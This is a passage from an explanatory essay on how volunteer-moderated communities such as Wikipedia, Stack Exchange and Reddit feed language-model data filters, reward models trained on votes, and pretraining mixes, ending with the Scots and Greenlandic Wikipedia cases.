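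Several later projects also combine the approaches. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes using the DataComp-LM classifier alongside a second one trained on synthetic text and pages that a language model had graded. The positive examples for *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of small models, include highly graded web pages and educational materials as well as OpenHermes and r/explainlikeimfive. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports testing two sets of positive examples: OpenHermes with r/explainlikeimfive, and the highest-scoring pages from the project's own data.

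Style also skews model-written grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. They then scored both versions with three classifiers trained on model-written grades, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

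The rewritten pages scored higher on all three classifiers. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two averages rose by about 0.4. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, failed in their original form but passed after rewriting. The average FineWeb-Edu score also rose in each of 26 subject areas.

Some of this increase may be deserved, because a well-organised page can be easier to learn from than a messy one with the same facts. The rewriting model may also have added or lost information, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that their numbers are approximate. They did not train a language model on the rewritten pages, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown. But the experiment suggests that someone might get a false or worthless page past a filter just by making its style more encyclopedic.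 They could publish the page on their own site, where no editors would check it as they would a change to Wikipedia.

To find out where the problem started, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 pages using the same instructions the language model had been given. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, which suggests that the classifiers had learned from grades that were already too generous. But the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages.

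These classifiers preferred text that looked like Wikipedia, even though nobody gave them Wikipedia as a positive set. The language models that wrote the grades may have learned this preference from Wikipedia and from pages that earlier filters had chosen for their resemblance to it. In that case, volunteers' standards still affect the selection, but through a model whose training data outsiders usually can't inspect. The models may equally have learned from textbooks and journals to give high grades to formal, orderly prose. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train a grading model without Wikipedia, its copies and the pages that cite or imitate it, then see whether the grades changed.

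Model-written grades reduce the need for new volunteer work, because a developer can grade next year's web pages without new votes or citations. The DataComp-LM classifier is a fixed file, so it doesn't need new votes either. But its standard for a good explanation is fixed too, and it has no information about words that came into use after its training.

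## How votes on answers become training signals for reward models

Votes can supply the preference pairs used to train reward models. A developer first has to decide when a difference in votes means one answer is better than another.

### Turning a thread into preference pairs

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built preference pairs from Stack Exchange's data dump. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a score:

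**score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer**

An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. For each question, two answers with different scores were selected, and the higher-scoring one was treated as better. Questions without two such answers were skipped.

Suppose a question has three answers. The accepted one has 7 upvotes, so it scores log₂(7 + 1) + 1 = 4. Another has 15 upvotes and scores log₂(15 + 1), which is also 4, so these two cannot form a pair. The last has 31 upvotes and scores 5, so it is the better answer when paired with either of the others.

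Because the score is logarithmic, each extra point takes about twice as many upvotes. The asker's acceptance is therefore worth about as much as doubling the upvotes, which in this example means eight more. Rounding removes small differences in popularity, so any unaccepted answer with 11 to 21 upvotes scores 4.

The reward model reads the question with one answer and produces a number, the reward. It does the same for the other answer, and training then reduces this loss:

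**loss = −log σ(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer)**

The sigmoid function, σ, turns the difference between the two rewards into a number between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the probability that the answer labeled better really is better. If the rewards are equal, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer's reward is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore raises the better answer's reward relative to the other's, most strongly for pairs the model ranks incorrectly. The formula does not account for how many votes separated the answers or why people cast them.

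Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs, and Reddit supplied another 1.1 million. For the Reddit pairs, Askell and colleagues compared two comments made at the same point in a thread and counted the one with more upvotes as better. They used only subreddits they believed had the best text, including r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, but also r/Showerthoughts and r/mildlyinteresting, where votes may have nothing to do with accuracy.

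Wikipedia has no votes on its text, so researchers used its edit histories. When an editor's comment said that a change reverted suspected vandalism, they labelled the restored section as better than the vandalised one, which gave 1.4 million pairs. They chose edits that had been quickly reverted, so the pairs probably teach a model more about obvious damage than about plausible errors.

Askell and colleagues trained models on all these pairs after pretraining and before training them on a smaller, purpose-made set of comparisons. They tested the models on tasks such as choosing the better summary or judging whether an action was acceptable. With 500 purpose-made pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 purpose-made pairs.

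However, training on votes with the pairwise loss alone typically gave worse results than skipping the stage. It helped consistently only when the model was also trained to predict the text of the better answer, perhaps because the pairwise loss by itself encourages shortcuts such as judging by length. Models also did better when the researchers turned each comparison into separate "good" and "bad" labels. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has learned one site's detailed ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another.

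### What more votes improved

Four years later, researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University used far more of this data. In *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they first trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. The Stack Exchange model did best on all five of their measures. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, it scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole network.

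Stack Exchange's stricter moderation may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues noticed that the site had few extremely short replies and suggested that moderation had filtered them out. But the sites also differ in their subjects and users, and the experiment did not separate these influences.

They then collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They scored answers more simply, subtracting downvotes from upvotes and counting acceptance as one extra upvote. Under this rule, the accepted answer in the example above has 8 points and ranks below the one with 15. The 2021 rule would have left this pair out.

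Training on more pairs made models of every size better at spotting responses that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. On tests with definite answers, such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved steadily, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve. On tests of people's or GPT-4's general preferences, models of all sizes failed to improve steadily with more pairs.

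Length explains part of this. Early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Further training mostly improved its accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer. The model therefore came to rely less on length, but some of the people and models whose preferences it had to predict still favoured longer answers.

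A one-vote lead could easily be an accident, so pairs of answers with larger vote gaps might make better training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training separate models on pairs with different gaps. The PPE-Human benchmark measures agreement with users of a chatbot comparison site, and the RM-Bench benchmark includes responses with subtle errors.

| Vote gap | PPE-Human | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
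|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 84.2 | 73.6 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 85.5 | 73.2 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 85.2 | 71.1 |

They concluded that the size of the vote gap did not matter. The narrowest gap gave the worst result on RewardBench and the best on RM-Bench, so the table gives no general reason to discard pairs of answers with close vote counts. A large gap may also be a weaker sign of quality than it seems, because answers that are already popular tend to attract more votes.

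### What a vote measures

Readers see the top answer first and may never reach the others. In an experiment that asked people to choose the best of several answers, *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that position could make an answer's popularity a poor reflection of its quality. The effect was stronger when more answers were visible. Once the researchers accounted for position, an answer's apparent popularity made almost no difference to whether people chose it.

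Acceptance also affects later votes. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that when a question had many answers, people were more likely to vote for an answer after it was accepted than before. The 2021 scoring rule may therefore count the asker's opinion twice, once as the bonus point and again through the votes that acceptance attracted.

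Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to remove the effects of an answer's position and earlier votes. They used the order in which votes arrived to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been at the top, with its earlier votes evenly split. They then compared the rankings with GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In eight example communities, the ordinary vote ranking scored between 0.06 and 0.18, and the adjusted one between 0.15 and 0.26. GPT-4o has biases too, so the low figures do not prove that voters were wrong. But the adjusted ranking also agreed better than the ordinary one with the tone of users' comments in most of the 120 communities.

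Timing also affects votes, because earlier comments have more time to collect them. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) therefore built a dataset of Reddit preferences by keeping a pair only if the preferred comment was posted later and still got at least twice as many upvotes. This makes each remaining comparison more convincing, but it discards every pair in which the earlier comment really was better.

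Even without these biases, a vote would not be a test of correctness. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict human choices in 42 tasks, from accepted answers to popular jokes. On Stack Exchange's mathematics site, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answers askers accepted, scoring at most 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and skipped no steps, scored about 0.65. The checks may have missed real errors, and correctness cannot separate two answers that are both right. Still, a reward model trained on these choices would learn something about clear explanation as well as truth.

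Spangher and colleagues found that misdirection was one of the best predictors of upvotes on r/Jokes, though it would be a fault in medical advice. They also found that community votes were harder to explain with written criteria than the decisions of editors or prize judges. Votes may therefore contain information that a developer could not easily capture in a list of rules.

On a well-kept site, volunteers' deletions also leave mostly relevant answers, so a model that compares only those answers has few examples from which to learn to reject irrelevant ones. To address this, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, added answers to similar but different questions as bad examples. On a ranking measure where 100 is perfect, their model's score for Stack Exchange rose from 31 to 64. The test included many such mismatched answers,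 so the gain on ordinary threads would probably be smaller. The researchers also found that a model trained on upvotes alone gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people had rated highly.

### Different communities, different preferences

The same reply can be popular in one subreddit and unpopular in another. Kumar and colleagues collected more than a million pairs of replies from 187 subreddits, chosen partly because their members had different values or expected different kinds of answer. They then trained reward models with and without the name of the subreddit. Including the name raised accuracy in all five subject areas, but only by 0.1 (science) to 1.2 (gender and sexuality) percentage points. Without the name, accuracy was 63% to 66%.

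Including the subreddit's name made more difference when language models were trained to write replies directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 was asked which reply would get more upvotes in the subreddit, it chose the one from the model given the name in 55% to 62% of comparisons. Human raters also preferred that model's replies, by 46.5% to 37.1%, although many did not regularly use the subreddits they were judging. Giving the model the wrong name made its replies worse. The benefit was smaller when the question already made the subreddit easy to guess, which may also explain the small gains in the reward models.

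Other researchers have built community differences into their systems. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a tool that helps moderators find posts worth encouraging, with a separate score predictor for each subreddit. *PrefPalette* (2025) models preferences in 680 subreddits through 19 attributes, including formality, sarcasm and respect for tradition. A developer could not get the same information from the subreddits' rules, or reliably from a general-purpose language model. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared those rules with the language that earns upvotes and found that the rules did not teach users how to make a welcome contribution. *VASTU* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models struggle to recognise what online communities value.

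Wang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that preferences carry over well between subjects. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared programming, mathematics and other topics within Stack Exchange, where the sites share a voting system and similar ideas of a good answer, while Kumar and colleagues looked for communities that disagreed. A reward model trained on pooled votes is therefore more reliable for judging explanations of a proof than discussions of immigration, where it may learn the opinions of whichever community supplied the most pairs.

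### Votes beside paid raters and automatic checks

One current research use of votes is in mental health support. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to help people write replies on r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit where people in distress seek support. They first trained it to imitate well-received comments. For the preference pairs, they matched comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15%, requiring a gap of at least 15 points. They also paired popular human comments with the model's own attempts, treating the human comments as better. This gave 4,390 pairs. Paid participants then rated replies, which supplied 675 more pairs for a final round of training.

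Before that final round, participants gave the model's replies an average of 4.36 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.93 for the original Reddit comments and 4.27 for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The safety scores were 4.47, 3.15 and 4.52, respectively. Participants did not rate the model before training, so the study can't show how much the votes contributed. The study also measured how paid raters judged the replies, not whether the replies helped anyone in distress. Kim and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders, and they chose r/SuicideWatch partly because its moderators enforce strong norms.

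The clearest public example from a major developer is Qwen. In the company's own training process, Wang and colleagues used their vote-trained model as the starting point for a reward model that then learned from in-house preference data. The language model trained with this reward model scored 64.5 on Qwen's internal programming test, versus 56.6 with a reward model trained without the votes, and 78.1 versus 73.5 on creative writing.

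Spangher and colleagues write, however, that developers now improve models mainly with written principles, scoring guides and automatic checks. Wang and colleagues report that rule-based rewards have reduced the need for reward models in mathematics and programming, where running the code or comparing the final answer gives a more direct signal than a vote. They consider reward models indispensable for subjective tasks, but more Stack Exchange votes brought no steady improvement on those tasks, and they recommend better methods of collecting human judgements over simply adding more votes. Votes may still be a cheap first stage, since the Qwen model's creative writing improved when its reward model started from them. Few leading developers disclose what their reward models learned from, so it is unknown how many use votes this way.

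## How much model performance depends on volunteer-curated sources

The best-known ablations, in which researchers train models with and without a particular source, date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. In most of them, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange made little difference to benchmark scores. These results don't show that volunteers' work is unimportant, because the rest of the training text also owed a good deal to volunteers.

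### Removing one group of sources at a time

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues sorted the 22 parts of The Pile into nine groups. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole collection and nine more with a different group left out each time. They then taught each model the question-answering format using Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and gave it 27 question-answering tests.

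The groups mix material from different sites. Stack Exchange is in "code and math", with GitHub and a collection of math problems. "Social" contains chat logs, emails, subtitles and posts from the technology forum Hacker News, but nothing from Reddit. Reddit's influence is in "OpenWeb", which contains pages that its users linked to and upvoted. The table shows six of the nine removals, with changes relative to the model trained on everything.

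| Group removed | Share of the text | Question answering | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Code and math, including Stack Exchange | 19.1% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −2.1 |

Removing Common Crawl lowered question-answering scores the most, but Common Crawl was about thirteen times as large as Wikipedia. For each percentage point of text removed, the score fell by about 0.18 for Common Crawl, 0.14 for Wikipedia and 0.20 for the pages linked from Reddit. On this rough measure, text that volunteers had written or recommended contributed about as much as other web text, and books contributed twice as much.

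Even that comparison may be too precise. Without Wikipedia, scores fell by 5.3 on tests drawn from web text and rose by 7.2 on a set of deliberately altered questions, but the average of −0.3 hides both changes. Scores on the web tests fell by at least 2.5 after each of the nine removals, even that of court filings and patents, so the full model may have scored unusually well on them by chance. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so there is no way to check, and differences of 0.3 or 0.4 mean very little.

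We can learn almost nothing about Stack Exchange from the result for code and math, because GitHub was removed at the same time and the tests didn't require any programming.

Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output more than any other removal. Most of the increase came from innocuous prompts, where the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts rose from 45.4% to 49.4%. The figure for toxic prompts barely changed, and the change on prompts about gender, race and religion was within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that Wikipedia made the model more civil. Removing the pages linked from Reddit lowered toxic output, which is plausible because Reddit users can upvote links to pages full of insults.

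### Adding curated sources to web text

In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues added sources instead of removing them. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text alone and on a mixture of 67% web text and 33% Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, books, arXiv research papers and GitHub code. The proportions came from Meta's first LLaMA model. They repeated the comparison with four selections from Common Crawl, ranging from the lightly filtered C4 to their own DCLM-Baseline. The scores are for CORE, their average of 22 tests.

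| Web text | Alone | With curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding the curated sources helped less as the web text improved, and it hurt performance with the best web text. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the curated sources replaced a third of the web pages. Many of the pages replaced in C4 were poor, but most of those replaced in DCLM-Baseline were good.

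The five sources were added together, so these figures can't be used to tell which of them helped. Wikipedia may have raised the score on DCLM-Baseline while GitHub code and research papers lowered it, or the reverse. CORE also gives little weight to programming or mathematics. Li and colleagues wanted their largest model to be broadly useful, so they added code and mathematical text to DCLM-Baseline when they trained it.

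In 2023, the team behind Falcon, a family of open models, argued that well-filtered web pages could match curated collections, and built the RefinedWeb dataset entirely from Common Crawl. When Li and colleagues tested datasets by training 7-billion-parameter models on them, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on the CORE benchmark, compared with 35.3 for RedPajama and 35.0 for Dolma, which both include Wikipedia and other curated sources.

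Part of that lead may come from better text extraction rather than curation. RedPajama and Dolma took their web text from Common Crawl files that had already been stripped of page code, and these files are rather messy. In a separate test with smaller models, switching from those files to a better extraction program raised CORE from 20.7 to at least 24.1, a bigger gap than the one between RefinedWeb and its rivals.

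### Making a trained model forget a site

Retraining a model for every source takes a lot of compute. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, instead tried to make a finished model, Llama-2-7B, unlearn one dataset at a time. They adjusted the model's weights to make the chosen dataset's text less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. Whenever the model got worse at predicting other text, they paused and retrained it on samples of that text until it recovered. They stopped when the chosen dataset was as hard for the model to predict as the same words in scrambled order had been for the original model.

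After the model forgot Stack Exchange, its score on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, fell from 17.0 to 0.6. Its score on HumanEval, another programming test, fell from 12.8 to zero, while its score on the exam questions of MMLU stayed at about 46. When the model forgot Wikipedia instead, its programming scores rose slightly, but its score on TyDiQA, a test of questions in many languages, fell from 23.7 to 7.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia helps a model connect languages because its editions cover many of the same subjects.

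These effects are much larger than those in the other experiments, but the method probably exaggerates them. A model trained without Stack Exchange would still predict the site's sentences much more easily than scrambled words, because it would have learned English from other sources. The stopping rule therefore damages the model more than leaving the site out of its training data would.

Some of the results are also hard to believe. Forgetting all of GitHub lowered the MBPP score only from 17.0 to 14.4, while forgetting HTML, the language of web page layout, lowered it to 0.8. This suggests that the procedure sometimes broke the model's ability to produce a usable answer, regardless of how much programming knowledge it retained. The finding that Stack Exchange matters for code is plausible, but the measured size of the effect is unreliable.

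### What Olmo 3 uses

The Allen Institute for AI, unlike most developers, publishes its data mixes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe every stage of training for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up about 0.04% of the pretraining mix, or roughly 2.4 billion tokens out of 5.9 trillion. The copies date from March 2023, more than two years before the models came out. Stack Exchange has no entry of its own, so its threads can enter pretraining only among the web pages. (The similarly named Stack-Edu is code from GitHub.)

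Text derived from volunteer communities makes up a larger share of mid-training, which uses 100 billion tokens. Flashcards generated from Reddit account for 5.9% of that stage, and reading-comprehension questions generated from Wikipedia for another 3.0%. The roughly 101 million flashcard texts average 58 tokens each. A language model turned the source text into questions and answers, so neither dataset consists of the communities' own words.

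The flashcards make up only about 0.1% of all the text the model reads, but they can still have a noticeable effect because the model reads them in mid-training, near the end. Each batch of text shifts the model's weights a little, and a fact from early pretraining can fade as trillions of later tokens shift the same weights again. By mid-training, little text remains to overwrite what the model learns. Developers also usually reduce the size of the shifts towards zero at this point, so that the model settles on the material it is reading. Ettinger and colleagues included questions and answers partly to help the model retrieve knowledge it had already acquired, so the flashcards may improve its answers without teaching it much about Reddit's subjects.

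The researchers tested candidate datasets for this stage with a short ablation. They continued training one copy of a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, then compared the two. This measures a dataset where it has the most influence, at half of the added training data. Promising datasets then went into full 100-billion-token trials alongside the others. For the flashcards, however, the short ablation combines the value of Reddit's content with the value of turning it into short questions, and only the value of the content relates to volunteers' work.

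*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same institute chose the pretraining shares. The researchers trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of sources. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts how well any mixture will perform, then picked the mixture with the best prediction. In their trials with 1-billion-parameter models, mixtures chosen this way performed about 12% better than mixtures in which each source's share was proportional to its size.

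The method also limits how often a source can repeat, because too much repetition makes a model worse. For Olmo 3, the limit was roughly four to seven times. English Wikipedia is only a few billion tokens long, so even seven copies would have been well under 1% of the mix. Its share would therefore be small whatever its value per page. But 0.04% is about one copy at most, so the formula apparently predicted little gain from repeating Wikipedia. The tests behind these predictions mainly covered mathematics, programming and general question answering, where knowing an obscure date or village matters little.

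Other developers can inherit these choices when they reuse a data mix. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) trained a new family of research models on the Olmo 3 pretraining mix and kept its published shares, including the same 0.04% for Wikipedia.

### Why small differences can mislead

Removing the Wikipedia dump from the training data leaves copies and quotations of its articles in the web crawl. Such an experiment therefore measures the value of an extra copy of Wikipedia, which may well be small even if a model trained with no trace of Wikipedia would do badly. The experiment on The Pile shows how well one source can replace another. Removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover much of the same material.

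Their tests were also poorly suited to measuring Wikipedia's value as pretraining data, because many of them include a passage, often from Wikipedia, with the question. A model can find the answer in the passage without remembering anything from pretraining.

Volunteers had also influenced the selection of the remaining web pages. The Pile filtered its Common Crawl pages with a classifier that treated pages linked from Reddit as examples of quality. The model trained without "OpenWeb" therefore lost the pages Reddit users recommended but kept a much larger set chosen for resembling them. DCLM-Baseline relied on r/explainlikeimfive in a similar way. Its success without curated sources shows that a model can do well on general benchmarks without the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange dumps, but not that its developers could have managed without volunteers' judgement.

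Another experiment by Longpre and colleagues gives an idea of how much this indirect influence might matter. They scored the pages in C4 with a classifier trained to recognise text like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Dropping the 27% of pages least like these sources raised the average question-answering score by 1.2, while dropping the 27% most like them lowered it by 3.1. Text in the style of Wikipedia and books was therefore useful to the model, although removing Wikipedia itself from The Pile had lowered the score by only 0.3. It is unknown how much of the benefit is due to Wikipedia and how much to books.

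Model size is also a problem, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't store many rare facts and so has few to lose when a source of them is removed. The close match between small and larger models in the DataComp-LM tests was in CORE scores for whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether removing Wikipedia would hurt a large model's performance more than a small one's.

The most serious weakness, I think, is in the choice of benchmarks.

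Ettinger and colleagues compared ten models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. All scored between 70% and 90% on MMLU, but none scored above 38% on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works that are often obscure. These models have the most to learn about rare facts, for which a single encyclopedia article or forum answer may be the only good source. An ablation scored on questions about the population of a small town, or the fix for an uncommon printer fault, might show a far larger benefit from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange than one scored on CORE.

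### Testing moderation directly

None of these experiments separates the effect of moderation from the effect of the underlying text. A direct test would train two identical models on the same forum, one on the posts as first written and the other on what remained after volunteers moderated them.

The moderated version would be shorter than the original, because moderators delete posts. A third model should therefore train on the original posts with the same amount of text deleted at random. If the moderated version produced a better model than the original did, but not a better one than the randomly cut version did, the benefit would have come from having less text rather than from the moderators' choices. Each version would also need several training runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

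Cost is not the main obstacle. Ettinger and colleagues price an hour on an H100 chip at $2. At that price and the training times Li and colleagues estimated, five runs of each of the three versions would cost about $7,200 with 1.4-billion-parameter models and about $111,000 with 7-billion-parameter models, which could store more facts.

The original posts are harder to get. A researcher studying Reddit would need an archive that saved comments before moderators acted on them. Wikipedia would be easier, because its edit history is public. The researcher could build one copy of Wikipedia from revisions that editors later reverted and another from the revisions they restored. They could then vary the share of bad revisions to see how many it takes to change a model's answers.

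Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only the effect of removing and correcting posts, and would miss the effect of discouraging bad ones. People who expect a subreddit to remove insults may not bother to post them, so the "unmoderated" copy would still come from a moderated community.

A comparison by Zhao and colleagues comes fairly close, although it concerns votes rather than deletions. They split Stack Exchange questions and answers in half by number of likes and made Llama-2-7B forget each half separately. In the table, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

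| Test | Original model | Less-liked half forgotten | More-liked half forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 39.2 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| MBPP | 17.0 | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| GSM8K | 16.5 | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| MMLU | 45.9 | 45.8 | 44.4 |

Forgetting the more popular half of the answers did more harm on four of these five tests, which fits the idea that votes identify useful text. The HumanEval result was the opposite, and the method's erratic results elsewhere are a reason for caution. Popular answers may also be longer or cover more common subjects, which could explain part of the difference. Every answer in both halves had more than five likes, so the comparison is between good answers and very popular ones and excludes the bad posts that moderators spend their time on.

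Automatic filters roughly imitate moderators who remove abuse. Longpre and colleagues used a program trained on forum comments to find toxic pages in C4. Removing the worst 24% of pages reduced toxic output by 35%, but lowered question-answering scores by 2.0 and made the model slightly worse at recognising toxic text. The lower scores may partly reflect the smaller amount of training text, and a program that flags whole pages is much cruder than a moderator who knows the community. Still, a model trained on a well-moderated forum could be more civil without being more accurate, so the direct test would have to measure civility and accuracy separately.

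## What models learn from communities with too few moderators

Some online communities have gone for years with hardly any competent moderation, or under moderators who abused their powers, and developers copied their text anyway. These cases are the closest thing to a natural experiment on missing moderation. But there is usually good evidence only that a site's pages were bad, with some evidence that a developer trained on them and very little that the training made a model's answers worse.

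### Scots Wikipedia

In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that thousands of articles on Scots Wikipedia were not in Scots, a language closely related to English. An American teenager who did not speak Scots had written them. *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* (Rivero, 2020) calls the result "English with a put-on Scottish accent" and says these articles made up most of the edition, but the usual count is about 23,000 articles, or between a third and a half of it.

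The teenager apparently believed the Scots was genuine. Vandalism filters don't look for sincere mistakes, and an editor who doesn't know Scots can't spot them. A writer for Slate remarked in 2014 that the site read like English in a Scottish accent, but the articles stayed up for another six years.

The false Scots almost certainly entered training data. In late 2018, nearly two years before the discovery, Google released a multilingual version of BERT trained entirely on Wikipedia in about 100 languages, including Scots. Meta's fastText language identifier, which recognises Scots, was also trained partly on Wikipedia. Developers use such tools to sort web crawls by language, so the bad articles may also have affected which other pages were classified as Scots.

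David Yarowsky, a computer scientist whom Rivero interviewed, warned that problems like the false Scots on Wikipedia damage language technology, but the article reports no test of a model. Ordinary testing might have missed the damage, because a model that had learned false Scots would do well on a test written in false Scots. Jeanna Matthews, another computer scientist in the article, pointed out that developers often test models against Wikipedia text.

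Within days, 74 volunteers had joined a Facebook group for Scots editors and planned a day of rewriting. Editors later deleted most of the teenager's articles, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to 34,000 in November 2026.

### Why small languages are most exposed

Wikipedia is a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but multilingual BERT was pretrained only on Wikipedia, so its Scots data included the teenager's articles and nothing from outside the site. Even developers who use more sources can find little besides Wikipedia in some languages. Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for models translating some African languages with millions of speakers, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona, according to a 2020 estimate that Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025. A German team found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible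 online source for 27 languages.

Developers often increase this dependence on purpose. If a model read every language in proportion to the available text, it would see very little of the small ones. For multilingual BERT, Google therefore chose text by this rule:

**chance of choosing a language ∝ (its share of all the text)^0.7**

Suppose there is 1,000 times as much English text as Icelandic. The adjustment lowers the ratio of English to Icelandic passages in training from 1,000 to 1,000^0.7, or about 126, so the model trains on each Icelandic page about eight times as often as each English page. This helps the model learn Icelandic, but it also repeats any mistakes in the Icelandic pages.

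The number of people available to catch those mistakes varies enormously between editions. The table gives recent figures for six of them, where "active" means having edited from an account in the past 30 days.

| Edition | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 410,387 | 6,505 | 63 |
| Persian | 1,121,086 | 8,429 | 133 |
| Icelandic | 60,669 | 239 | 254 |
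| Minangkabau | 230,224 | 80 | 2,878 |
| Ladin | 183,277 | 44 | 4,165 |
| Tatar | 710,331 | 106 | 6,701 |

A high ratio means that hardly anyone is checking the articles. Forty-four people can't review 183,000 articles, and some of them may have made only one minor correction. The articles may still be accurate, since a bot can produce accurate pages about villages.

Bulk translation may be a greater danger to smaller Wikipedia editions than vandalism. Johnson and Lescak note that smaller editions can attract less vandalism than large ones. However, smaller editions often have looser rules on translation. English Wikipedia lets only selected editors use its tool for creating articles by translation, while many smaller editions make it widely available. An enthusiastic outsider can therefore add a lot of text to the editions with the fewest people able to correct it.

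The wider web is a poor substitute for Wikipedia in these languages. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues had speakers check samples from 205 collections of text in particular languages, taken from five large public datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half the sentences were acceptable. One of the datasets, WikiMatrix, consists of sentences from different Wikipedia editions that a program matched as translations. According to Johnson and Lescak, its problems seem to have come from the automatic matching and from how Wikipedia divides up languages, so better editing alone would not have prevented them.

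Rare languages are hard to find in a web crawl because even a very accurate program can select far more wrong pages than right ones. If a language appears on one page in a million, a program that always recognises it but also mistakes one in 10,000 other pages for it will select about 100 wrong pages for each real one. The resulting collection will be 99% junk, although the program is right 99.99% of the time. Speakers of the language would spot this in minutes if a developer asked them to check.

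### Greenlandic and machine-translated editions

Greenlandic Wikipedia had even fewer people to look after it. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close it. In a comment reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee explained that the language has roughly 60,000 speakers but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some came from experimental translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. One active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, was left to find and delete the nonsense.

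The edition closed later that month, on the same day as the Cree edition. The committee said any remaining content should move to the Incubator, a Wikimedia site for editions that are not ready to stand alone, so that speakers could still revive the edition. Its main reason for the closure was the risk to the language itself, regardless of any effect on AI.

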